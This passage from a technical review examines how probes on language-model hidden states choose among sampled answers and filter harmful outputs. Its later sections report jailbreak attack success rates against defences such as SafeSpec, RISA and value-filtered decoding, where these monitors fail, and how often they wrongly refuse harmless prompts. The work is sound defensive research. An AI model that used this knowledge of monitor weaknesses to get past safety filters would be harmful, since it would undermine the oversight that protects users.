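Measuring each candidate's distance from the centre of its pool gives each one a separate score. *Silence the Judge* (2026) uses this distance as a training reward, not to select outputs at deployment. In an analysis of 1,000 sampled solutions on GSM8K, 913 correct ones lay at an average distance of 0.249 from the centre, and 34 incorrect ones at 1.029. But with so many correct solutions, the centre is bound to lie among them. If most of a pool shared the same mistake, the centre would probably lie among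 the wrong answers, and the rare correct one would look like the outlier.

### Which neurons two answers share

Neuron-agreement decoding (NAD), which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, also looks for consensus without labels. It uses neurons, the individual units inside each layer, many of which make particular tokens more or less likely. For each token in an answer, NAD finds the roughly 500 neurons that contributed most to it. The neurons found across all the tokens form the answer's set of activated neurons.

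The similarity of two answers is the number of neurons that both activate divided by the number that at least one activates. If one answer activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 2, 3, 4 and 5, they share three of five neurons, so their similarity is 0.6. The main version of NAD adds up each candidate's similarities to its nearest neighbours and returns the candidate with the highest total. A simpler rule, MinAct, returns the candidate that activated the fewest neurons.

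The table gives accuracy with 64 candidates. AIME here combines the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

| Model | Benchmark | Average candidate | Majority vote | Nearest neighbours | Fewest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Think | AIME | 74.6% | 86.7% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think | GPQA | 66.3% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | AIME | 70.6% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 75.0% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 58.1% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 61.1% |
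| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME | 51.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GPQA | 59.2% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Neuron agreement came close to majority voting in five rows and fell well short in one. Because voting is far simpler, neuron agreement would be most valuable for code, where majority voting on programs isn't possible. On code, however, the nearest-neighbour rule beat the average candidate in only five of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

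MinAct is based on the observation that correct answers to AIME problems activate fewer neurons than incorrect ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that the difference also appears when they compare answers at the same number of tokens, which suggests that it does not just reflect longer answers having more chances to activate new neurons. MinAct does not transfer well to code, where choosing the program with the *most* activated neurons sometimes worked better.

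NAD can also choose after only 32 tokens and finish just the chosen answer. This uses about 98% fewer tokens than generating 64 full answers, but generating a single answer would use 98.4% fewer, so the useful comparison is with a single random answer. On AIME, Qwen3-4B-Think scored 80.0% with early nearest-neighbour selection, versus 74.6% for its average answer and 86.7% for the full majority vote. On GPQA, none of the four NAD rules beat R1-Qwen3-8B's average answer when choosing this early. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that confidence over the first 1,000 tokens did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

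### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) asked whether information about success is spread across the whole hidden state or concentrated in a few of its entries, which they call neurons. Their method is only partly training-free, because they first train a small neural network as a probe. They then remove the inputs with the smallest weights and check whether the probe's predictions get worse. They found that the probe doesn't need most of its inputs.

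Two groups of the model's neurons are named after cells in the brain's reward system. The activations of *value neurons* predict the model's chance of success, and those of *dopamine neurons* track how much a reasoning step changes that chance. If 40% of continuations sampled before a paragraph succeed and 80% of those sampled after it do, the change is +0.4. The labels come from outcomes, and estimating these changes requires sampling many continuations from points within a solution.

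Xu and colleagues read the value neurons before the model starts its answer, so the readings cannot rank candidates for the same question. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on the full hidden state and 0.62 for the length of the question.

Dopamine neurons can help choose among candidates because they respond to what the model has written. In a test on MATH500, three models generated four versions of each next paragraph and kept the one that the probe scored highest. Average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for keeping a random version and 65.0% for a majority vote over full answers. The baseline results are odd, though. With the smaller Qwen model, random choice scored 77.3%, greedy decoding 69.6% and the majority vote only 64.8%. The probe beat random choice by 2.3 points on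 that model and by about 8 on each of the other two.

### A direction from fifty questions

CLUE ranks candidates by their distance from a point. A closely related score measures how far each candidate lies along the line from the failures to the successes. In the two-dimensional example, that line has direction (3, −3), or (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1. The dot product of this unit vector with each candidate's Δh is 0.71 for A, 4.24 for B and −1.41 for C. B, which CLUE ranked last, now ranks first because it lies furthest in the direction of the successes.

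Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, estimate such a direction from 50 multiple-choice questions. For question Q_i, let h(Q_i, A) be the hidden state at the last token when the prompt contains the question followed by answer A, scaled to length 1. They compute

d_i = h(Q_i, right answer) − average of h(Q_i, wrong answers)

then average the d_i over the 50 questions and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction δ. The score of a new answer is

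s = δ · h(Q, A)

which takes one pass through the model and one dot product per candidate. Subtracting the wrong answers is essential. A direction from "no answer" to "right answer" mostly captures that some answer is present. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, it selected the right option only 27.6% of the time with Gemma-2-2B, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while the contrastive direction reached 66.5%.

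A logistic regression trained on the same labelled answers came within 2.1 points of the direction's accuracy, so with this little data, averaging loses almost no accuracy. The method used more than fifty labels in total, because Armstrong and colleagues also used labelled questions to choose the layer, which was usually about two thirds of the way through the model.

Different tasks need different directions. Armstrong and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to compare directions from ARC-Challenge, biology questions and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. No pair had a similarity above 0.31 in any of five models, and most were below 0.17. Noise from using only 50 questions pushes these figures towards zero, but transfer tests support the same conclusion. In three small models, the ARC direction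 raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 5 to 13 points over the baseline, while TruthfulQA's own direction raised it by 38 to 45. On HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, the ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

These tests supply the candidate answers, but the method failed when the model had to write its own. Armstrong and colleagues generated five answers to each TriviaQA question and selected one with the ARC direction. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% of greedy decoding, while a perfect selector would have reached 46.7%. They attribute this to the difference in format between short answer options and full sentences, and suggest calibrating on generated answers, which they did not test.

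Even with supplied answers, the direction was compared only with a weak baseline. The baseline scored each option by the average log-probability of its tokens, without showing the model the other options, and was correct on only 35% to 48% of ARC-Challenge questions. The direction's accuracy was 10 to 32 points higher on ARC-Challenge and 38 to 52 points higher on TruthfulQA. These gains do not show that the direction would beat prompting the model with all the options and having it answer with a letter.

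## What internal signals add to the text and the output probabilities

A probe that ranks answers well is still unnecessary if a simpler method ranks them just as well. The alternatives are to rank answers by their length and format, by scores from a second model that reads the text, by the generating model's own output probabilities, or by a vote among the candidates.

An ideal reader of the full text could judge an answer's correctness as well as any probe. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that activations result from a fixed computation on the prompt and the tokens written so far. They therefore can't carry information about correctness that the full text lacks. Random sampling doesn't change this, because each sampled token becomes part of the text.

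Real readers fall short of that, and the generating model has already done much of the interpretation. A probe may therefore need less compute or be more accurate than the available readers, but its advantage depends on which reader it is compared with. The argument also assumes that the reader has access to all the text the model processed. A judge without the system prompt or a hidden reasoning trace can miss information that the activations contain.

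### Length, format and the question

Kirin sampled four answers to each of a set of logic questions and had a probe pick one. On the 39 test questions with both successful and failed answers, the probe picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected from a random pick. A selector that used only simple facts, such as the answer's length and whether it reached the token limit, picked a correct answer 35 times. For 34 of the 39 questions, at least one answer gave no readable conclusion, and for 26 of those, avoiding such answers guaranteed a correct pick.

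Kirin then resampled until all four answers to each question were readable. On 32 mixed pools, the probe picked a correct answer 27 times and the simple selector 24 times, while a random pick would be correct 20.7 times on average. The probe may have a real advantage, but 32 pools are too few to establish it.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli found a larger effect of the same kind in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They had small models write conclusions to logical arguments and used two stronger language models to label them. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text, covering its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947. Internal probes reached 0.818, and adding them to the text features did not improve the prediction. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or incomplete conclusions, so their errors were recognizable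 from the text.

Poor labels can make a probe that detects an answer's length and wording appear to detect its correctness. When Villuri and colleagues labelled conclusions by keyword overlap, which depends partly on length and wording, 15.7% counted as correct, compared with 5.5% under the strict labels.

When researchers pool answers to different questions, the questions themselves are another easily obtained source of information. On 1,164 harder logic questions, Kirin's probe reached an AUROC of 0.683 from the first 48 tokens of reasoning. A baseline that used token probabilities and six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of rules, reached 0.681. Combining the probe with the baseline gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the increase included zero. The baseline had an unfair advantage because one of the six facts was which option was correct.

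*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares probes that read the hidden state just before the first answer token with four classifiers that use only features of the question. In predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the probes beat the best classifier by 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B on two trivia benchmarks, the margin was 21 to 25 points, so some models' states hold much more information than the tested features of the question. However, a signal read before the answer begins cannot be used to choose among sampled answers to the same question.

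### A language model reading the same text

A fairer test fine-tunes a pretrained language model to score the text, using the same labels as the probe. HSRM's text-only comparison does not do this, because its text scorer started from random weights.

Kirin's experiment compared a probe of the model's internal signals with two text classifiers on 73 pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of pairs, a fine-tuned DeBERTa (a language model built for tasks such as classification) in 72%, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies in 75%. All three used only the first 48 tokens.

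The probe seems to respond to something visible in those tokens. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. This would fit a model that concludes too quickly when it is wrong, which a reader of the text can also notice.

The comparison depends heavily on which model reads the text. The same probe clearly beat a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same pairs. If Kirin had tested only that reader, the hidden states would have seemed to contain information missing from the text. Q-Probe's advantage over a fine-tuned copy of the whole coding model calls for similar caution, because the training set was small and the probe may just need fewer labels.

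### The model's own verdict

A system can also show the model a candidate, ask whether it is correct, and measure how strongly the model favours YES over NO:

margin = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

This takes one extra pass per candidate, but no labelled answers and no access to hidden states.

Villuri and colleagues tested how much a probe adds to this margin. They gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises of 600 logical arguments, each once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one. Each invalid conclusion differed from the valid one by a single change, such as reversing a claim or exchanging two names. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%.

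A linear probe on the same model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The arguments followed 30 logical structures, and each test used a structure left out of the probe's training data. Recognising difficult arguments also could not help the probe, because every argument appears once with a valid conclusion and once with an invalid one.

The margin reached 0.887 without any training, so the model's logits ranked most valid conclusions above most invalid ones. But every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so a threshold of 0 gave every conclusion the same label and an accuracy of 50%. Raising the threshold to about 2.9 increased accuracy to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt instead moved the average margin close to zero, largely kept the ranking, and gave 81.4% accuracy. Letting the model reason at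 length before answering gave 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%.

The probe's advantage nearly disappears in larger models.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
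| Probe's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither YES nor NO. This did not affect the 8B model's margins.

A selector needs only the ranking, so a misplaced threshold would not hurt it, and best-of-N could use the 0.6B model's margins even though its written verdicts are worthless. If these AUROCs also held within each question and 20% of candidates were bad, then by the formula for two candidates, the 0.6B model's margin would cut the share of bad answers selected to 7.6%, and its probe would cut it to 5.2%. For the 8B model, the share would be 4.6% with the margin and 4.4% with the probe.

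Part of the probe's success came from how plausible a conclusion sounds. A probe given the conclusions without their premises still reached 0.817. But the hidden states also reflect whether a conclusion follows from its premises. On invalid conclusions that kept the same words but swapped who did what, the probe without the premises fell to 0.592, while the probe with them reached 0.915.

### Miscalibrated, concealed and absent knowledge

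When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to find out why.

| Case | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Equally low | Neither |

The logic task is mainly a case of miscalibration. In a test for the other cases, Qwen3-0.6B was given an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so a position alone could not reveal whether it was right. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no information about the answer to find. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, which means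 the model had worked out part of the answer but some of that information did not reach the logits.

Some failures fit none of the three cases. When the prompt replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the AUROC of the 4B model's margin could fall to 0.03, which is a nearly perfect ranking in reverse. Changing the threshold can't fix this, but a few labelled examples would reveal it.

These results are relevant to the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues inferred from their probes in *Inside-Out*. Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. But their evidence comes from synthetic logic tasks, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of facts such as which company makes a particular bus.

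### Adding hidden states to everything else

A probe that beats each easily computed signal separately may not improve a system that combines them. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore built a baseline from five kinds of information: the answer, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and token probabilities together with agreement between repeated samples. They trained a classifier on each kind and another to combine the five scores. Then they added a sixth score from the hidden states and measured the improvement.

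The tests used two cybersecurity tasks, one recall and one multiple choice. In the recall task, a model had to give the catalogue identifier of a described attack technique or software weakness, and a response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The table shows AUROC for detecting errors.

| Task | Model | Hidden states alone | Five other signals | All six | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
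| Recall | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9438 | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9148 | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8292 | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7916 | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are significantly different from zero, but their sizes have little to do with how well the hidden states do alone. On the recall task, the hidden-state probe has an AUROC of 0.944, lower than the 0.983 obtained from the identifier string alone. The classifier may have memorised identifiers that recur across prompts.

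In the multiple-choice results, the gain from hidden states depended heavily on what the baseline included. Without the token probabilities and repeated samples, Qwen's baseline AUROC fell to 0.568, and the gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the full system's AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.825. For Llama, which explained its choices, adding the full explanation to the baseline reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

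These figures pool answers to different questions, and the multiple-choice test scored only one answer per question. They indicate what hidden states would add to a filter for errors, but the gain could be larger or smaller when choosing among several answers to the same question.

### Where probes come out ahead

Gao compared monitors with and without activations on four tasks and found clear gains on two. For recognising high-stakes requests, adding activations to a word-based classifier raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957. But with thresholds meant to allow at most 5% false alarms, the share of such requests detected rose from 38% to 64%. For predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, activations raised the detection rate from 61% to 72%, even though the text baseline also included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model. Activations brought no reliable gain on the other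 two tasks, which involved agents that use tools or a web browser.

Probes can also be less sensitive to misleading wording than text classifiers are. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short word sequences or sentence embeddings.

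These gains all come from probes that read requests, in tests that pooled different requests, rather than from choosing between answers to the same prompt. Few experiments compare a probe with a strong text reader on answers to the same question, and in Kirin's the two performed about equally well.

A probe has less to add in best-of-N than in verification, because in best-of-N the model writes full answers, and their text often reveals their errors. In Villuri and colleagues' verification task, the answer is a single word, so its length and style cannot reveal an error. This makes the task a good test of what the model has computed.

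### When the majority is wrong

Agreement among finished candidates is also informative. Kirin tested a baseline that used each finished answer's length and confidence, facts about the question, and the number of other samples that agreed with the answer. Adding a probe on the first 48 tokens to this baseline did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to trust.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, show when choosing an answer by score can work better than choosing by vote. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of frozen Qwen3-VL models, which take both images and text. The training data paired real image captions with altered copies, such as one with a red fence changed to blue, and needed no human preference labels. They used the probes to choose among 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about images. A probe trained on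 one model's hidden states often scored another model's answers, so it served partly as an external judge that needed little compute.

| Selector | Answers from the 2B model | Answers from the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Highest likelihood under the 2B model | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Probe on the 2B model | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Probe on the 8B model | 76.2% | 74.0% |
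| Perfect selector | 94.0% | 88.4% |

The 8B model was often confidently wrong. On average, 85% of its answers to a question agreed, but the majority was wrong on about a third of the questions. For this model's answers, both probes and the likelihood score, which needs no training, clearly beat the vote. The difference between the likelihood score and the better probe was within the noise. For the 2B model's answers, the differences among the vote, the probes and the likelihood score were all within the noise. On two established benchmarks where agreement was a good guide to correctness, the vote beat the probe by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

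A probe's accuracy on standard reward-model benchmarks did not predict how well it chose among sampled answers. The probe on the 8B model did better on those benchmarks, but the probe on the 2B model chose better among the 8B model's answers. The results depended on whether the majority answer could be trusted, which a builder can check by labelling a sample of candidate pools.

Retraining a probe on the generator's own mistakes improved its choice of captions, even though its accuracy on one reward-model benchmark fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. Li, Fan and colleagues used 3,462 pairs of right and wrong outputs from the models whose outputs the probe would score. When the retrained probe chose among 16 captions, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower than with greedy decoding. The earlier probes had brought no improvement. An automatic check for absent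 objects supplied both the caption labels and the final measurement, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

### Probes and language-model judges

A strong language model is usually a better default judge than a probe when the extra computation is acceptable. It can reason about a candidate before giving a verdict, and a builder can change its instructions without collecting new labels. On a benchmark of four image and text tasks, Li, Fan and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model prompted as a judge matched the reference labels 64.6% of the time, versus 59.9% for a probe on the same model. However, the judge had to generate text for each verdict, while the probe needed one pass per response.

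Probes can outperform small language models used as judges. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that a linear probe with 5,377 parameters detected harmful prompts better than GPT-4o mini and several other language models. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 86.9 out of 100. The probe had learned from labelled examples, whereas the language models worked from a system prompt, so the labels may explain part of the probe's advantage.

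There are several situations in which a probe can be the better choice:

- **The service scores every output.** A probe's low cost matters most there.
- **The criterion is hard to put into a prompt.** Labelled examples can show what the builder wants, as in Prasad and colleagues' work on false claims.
- **The model's stated verdict is badly calibrated.** If the service can read logits, however, a fitted threshold may be enough.
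- **A judge can't read the text properly.** Kramár and colleagues cite work in which probes were a stronger defence than language models against cipher attacks, where users encode harmful requests.
- **The text may be deliberately misleading.** A later section examines whether probes detect this.

### Using both

Combining a probe with a text-based score helps when they make different mistakes. In Gao's test, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the text classifier detected 38% of high-stakes requests, the probe 50%, and the combination 64%. In the refusal test, the combination detected 72%, the same as the probe alone.

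A cascade combines a probe and a language-model judge using less compute, by running the probe on everything and the judge only where it is needed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) pairs probes with prompted and fine-tuned language models in this way. According to Kramár and colleagues, the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe.

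The same idea works for best-of-N. Suppose judging an answer takes a quarter of the computation needed to write it. Judging all 16 candidates then takes as much computation as writing four more answers. If a probe first reduces the pool to its four best candidates, judging them takes as much as writing one. The probe then only has to rank a right answer in the top four, not first. The judge can't recover a right answer that the probe ranked fifth, so the builder should measure how often each possible cut-off leaves a right answer in the pool.

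## Filtering harmful outputs with probes

A filter suits safety better than a selector because it can reject every candidate when all of them are harmful. The probes in this section predict harm instead of errors, and the systems that use them differ mostly in what they do after a probe flags an output. Some sample again, some substitute a fixed refusal, and those that AI companies run in production mostly block the output or pass it to a larger classifier.

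### Checking every token

Value-filtered decoding, the method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, filters candidate tokens at every step rather than whole answers. A probe uses the model's hidden state to estimate the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues as usual.

To train the probe, the researchers sampled 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B labelled each finished response as safe or unsafe. The researchers agreed with 256 of the 280 labels they checked by hand. Each token has the same label as its whole response, so the probe learns to predict whether an unfinished response will end up safe or unsafe.

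Generation then works as follows:

1. The model draws one token, and the probe scores the text with that token added.
2. If the score reaches the threshold c, the system keeps the token and moves on.
3. If not, the model draws 39 more candidates for the same position, and the system keeps the first one that passes.
4. If all 40 fail, the system keeps the one with the highest score.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The model begins by saying that it doesn't endorse illegal activities but can provide "some". Without the filter, the next word was "advice", and the response went on to discuss planning a heist. With the filter, the next word was "tips", and the response turned to learning about gemstones.

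Choosing a different token does not guarantee a safe response, because the model samples the rest at random. When a user asked about making Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered model refused. The filtered model began with the same refusal but diverged partway through and ended up describing a Molotov cocktail.

### Setting the threshold

An earlier section gave a limit on how often this filter interrupts safe responses, which holds only if the score is exactly the probability of a safe ending. The learned scores miss that probability by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. The researchers therefore choose c from data, using a technique called conformal risk control:

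1. They collect safe responses that the unfiltered model wrote to a separate set of prompts.
2. They record the lowest score that each response reaches at any token. A filter with threshold c would interrupt exactly those responses whose lowest score is below c.
3. They pick α, the largest acceptable chance of interrupting a safe response. With n responses, they raise c as far as possible while leaving at most (n + 1)α − 1 of the lowest scores below it, rounded down.

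With 99 safe responses and α = 5%, at most four scores may lie below the threshold c, so c is the fifth-lowest of the 99. A new safe response is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its lowest score has a 5% chance of falling below c.

This guarantee holds however bad the probe is. A useless probe leads to a low threshold that rejects very little. The guarantee requires new safe responses to come from the same mix of prompts as the calibration set, so a change in what users ask can break it. It also covers only safe responses that the filter interrupts, so it doesn't limit the share of harmful responses that get through.

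### What the safety gain costs

The table shows results on HH-RLHF, a dataset that includes many harmful requests. Without the filter, 84% of responses were harmless.

| Permitted share of safe responses interrupted (α) | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to the unfiltered response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
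| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

The filter brought no measurable gain when it was allowed to interrupt at most 5% of safe responses. Raising that limit to 45% cut harmful responses from 16% to 6.5%, and the measured rate of interruptions closely followed the limit. An interrupted response can still be a good one. Helpfulness fell by only five points between the 5% and 45% settings, within the margin of error. Part of any such fall is intended, because the judge counted a refusal to help with a crime as unhelpful.

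The filter needed surprisingly many interruptions, given that the probe's AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.96 in every quarter of the response. But those figures use the average score over each quarter, while the filter reacts to the single lowest-scoring token. They also pool responses to different prompts, which can inflate them.

Safety stops improving at α = 85%. In 68% of responses, all 40 candidates for at least one token fell below the threshold, so the system had to return a token that the filter had rejected.

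The researchers compared value-filtered decoding with three other methods that steer decoding with the same probe. It offered a similar trade-off between safety and helpfulness but stayed much closer to the model's normal output, because the other methods changed every response. It also tolerated random errors in the scores better than controlled decoding, which raises the probability of each token according to its score. In tests with various amounts of added noise, it produced more harmless responses than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. None of these tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

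### Rewriting a flagged segment

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) filters longer pieces of text and tests the method against jailbreaks. The system builds on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model writes quickly and a larger target model checks the result. A probe reads the target model's last layer at the end of each segment, so the safety signal comes from a different model than the one that drafted the text.

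If the safety score is below 0.4, the system deletes the segment and inserts a sentence instructing the model to check whether the text is harmful and to refuse if it is. The draft model then writes 20 new versions of the segment, and the system keeps the one with the highest safety score (best-of-20 sampling).

The table shows how much each part matters. Attack success is an average over seven jailbreak methods. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a benchmark of innocent questions that look dangerous.

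| Response to a flag | Attacks that succeed, Qwen3-32B | Harmless prompts refused, Qwen3-32B | Attacks that succeed, DeepSeek-70B | Harmless prompts refused, DeepSeek-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 1% | 51% | 5% |
| Refuse at once | 1% | 73% | 2% | 64% |
| 20 samples, no instruction | 44% | 6% | 45% | 7% |
| Instruction, one sample | 27% | 8% | 16% | 11% |
| Instruction and 20 samples | 7% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

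Refusing at the first flag stopped nearly all attacks, but the probe raises so many false alarms that the models became almost useless on sensitive topics. Rewriting the flagged segment instead lets a harmless conversation continue. A false alarm then uses some extra computation and may leave an odd sentence in the text, but the user still gets an answer.

The false alarms seem to be a weakness of this particular probe. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also tried a separate 0.6-billion-parameter guard model that read each finished response and blocked the unsafe ones. With Qwen3-32B, 2% of attacks succeeded and the system refused 22% of harmless prompts. The guard model was a far better basis for immediate refusal than the probe. One likely reason is that the probe's training data came from 1,031 harmful prompts and only 50 harmless ones. Half of the harmful prompts used DeepInception, one of the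 seven jailbreak methods in the test.

On ordinary mathematics and science questions, the probe triggered a rewrite about once every 25 prompts, and the system ran twice as fast as the target model alone. Under attack, it triggered nearly four rewrites per prompt and ran 13% slower than the target model.

### Replacing the whole answer

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, judge the prompt and then check whether the model's reaction fits. The model first writes a normal response, and a simple text check determines whether it is a refusal. A linear probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and estimates how strongly the request calls for a refusal. For some clearly worded requests, fixed rules supply this score instead. The system then takes one of three actions:

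- If the score is high and the model answered, it replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.
- If the score is low and the model refused, it asks the model to try once more, with some added guidance.
- In all other cases, it keeps the original response. This includes prompts that match no rule and whose hidden states lie unusually far from the probe's training data.

A calibration procedure like the one for value-filtered decoding sets two thresholds for each model, with a permitted error of 5% for each. The table shows rates before and after RISA. HarmBench contains harmful requests, while the OR-Bench and XSTest prompts here are harmless but sound risky.

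| Model | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20% → 7% | 26% → 24% | 12% → 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29% → 2% | 4% → 8% | 4% → 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6% → 1% | 55% → 46% | 7% → 13% |

RISA reduced unsafe answers on all three models, but its effect on harmless prompts was mixed. Replacing an unsafe answer with a fixed refusal always works once the system chooses to do so, but a model that wrongly refused a harmless prompt may refuse again on its second try.

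Refusal rates alone overstate RISA's benefit. On Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B refused 50% of prompts without RISA and 94% with it. But only 3% of its original answers were unsafe, so most of the answers RISA replaced were already acceptable.

Because the probe reads only the prompt, it can tell a system to refuse but can't find the safest of several answers.

### When the pool contains nothing safe

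Resampling helps only if the model has a reasonable chance of writing something safe. If a jailbreak makes 80% of continuations unsafe, 20 samples have a 99% chance of including at least one safe continuation. If it makes 99% of them unsafe, the chance falls to 18% (1 − 0.99^20), and even with a perfect probe, the selected continuation would be harmful in the other 82% of cases.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, conclude that attacks can leave a model with almost no chance of sampling a safe reasoning step. They studied three reasoning models that accept images as well as text, using attacks from the HADES benchmark. Partway through the reasoning, they sampled up to 20 versions of the next step and kept the one that scored highest on safety. Even with 20 samples, the best step scored below the safety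 threshold on all three models.

Adding the words "Wait, think safely" before sampling let the models cross the threshold with as few as two samples. The models could still produce safe reasoning, but under attack they almost never did so unprompted. The wording mattered, because "Wait, think again" left the scores too low.

An external reward model, not a probe, scored the steps in this experiment. But a probe would have had to choose from the same steps, so it could have done better only where the reward model misjudged them.

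The third row of the SafeSpec table shows a less extreme result from a similar test with a probe. Drawing 20 samples without the added instruction lowered attack success from 65% to 44% on Qwen3-32B, but only from 51% to 45% on DeepSeek-70B. Evidently, sampling can find safe continuations under some attacks but not others.

A system can avoid this limit by changing what the model is likely to write, as SafeSpec does with its instruction, or by returning text the model never sampled, as RISA does with its fixed refusal. Value-filtered decoding does neither, so if all 40 candidate tokens lead towards harm, it still returns one of them.

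Ghosal and colleagues found that intervening in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough to keep the rest of the response safe. Their full method adds the phrase only when a step scores below the threshold. It reduced attack success on HADES from 69% to 6% for one model, and from 63% to 6% for a different model on another benchmark.

### Cheap monitors in two stages

Companies that serve millions of users have a further concern, which is the cost of checking everything. Cunningham and colleagues, whose comparison of probes on prompts about biological weapons appeared in the first section, also tested probes as the first stage of a cascade, with a large classifier as the second. The cost per harmless prompt is

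total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. Suppose the probe adds 0.1% to the guarded model's computation, and the second classifier is as large as the guarded model itself. If the probe passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 0.1% + 5%, or 5.1%, compared with 100% for running the large classifier on everything.

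The probe doesn't need to be accurate enough to refuse prompts on its own, because only the large classifier can refuse them. The cascade therefore never refuses more harmless prompts than that classifier would alone. However, a harmful prompt that the probe misses never reaches the classifier, so the probe's threshold for flagging prompts has to be low.

In the tests, a cascade that started with a probe cut computation by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the probe cleared harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged. The main alternative to a probe was to retrain only the last layer of the guarded model as a classifier. This added an estimated 4% to the computation and worked about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25%. When the total overhead had to stay below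 5%, the probe was the better first stage.

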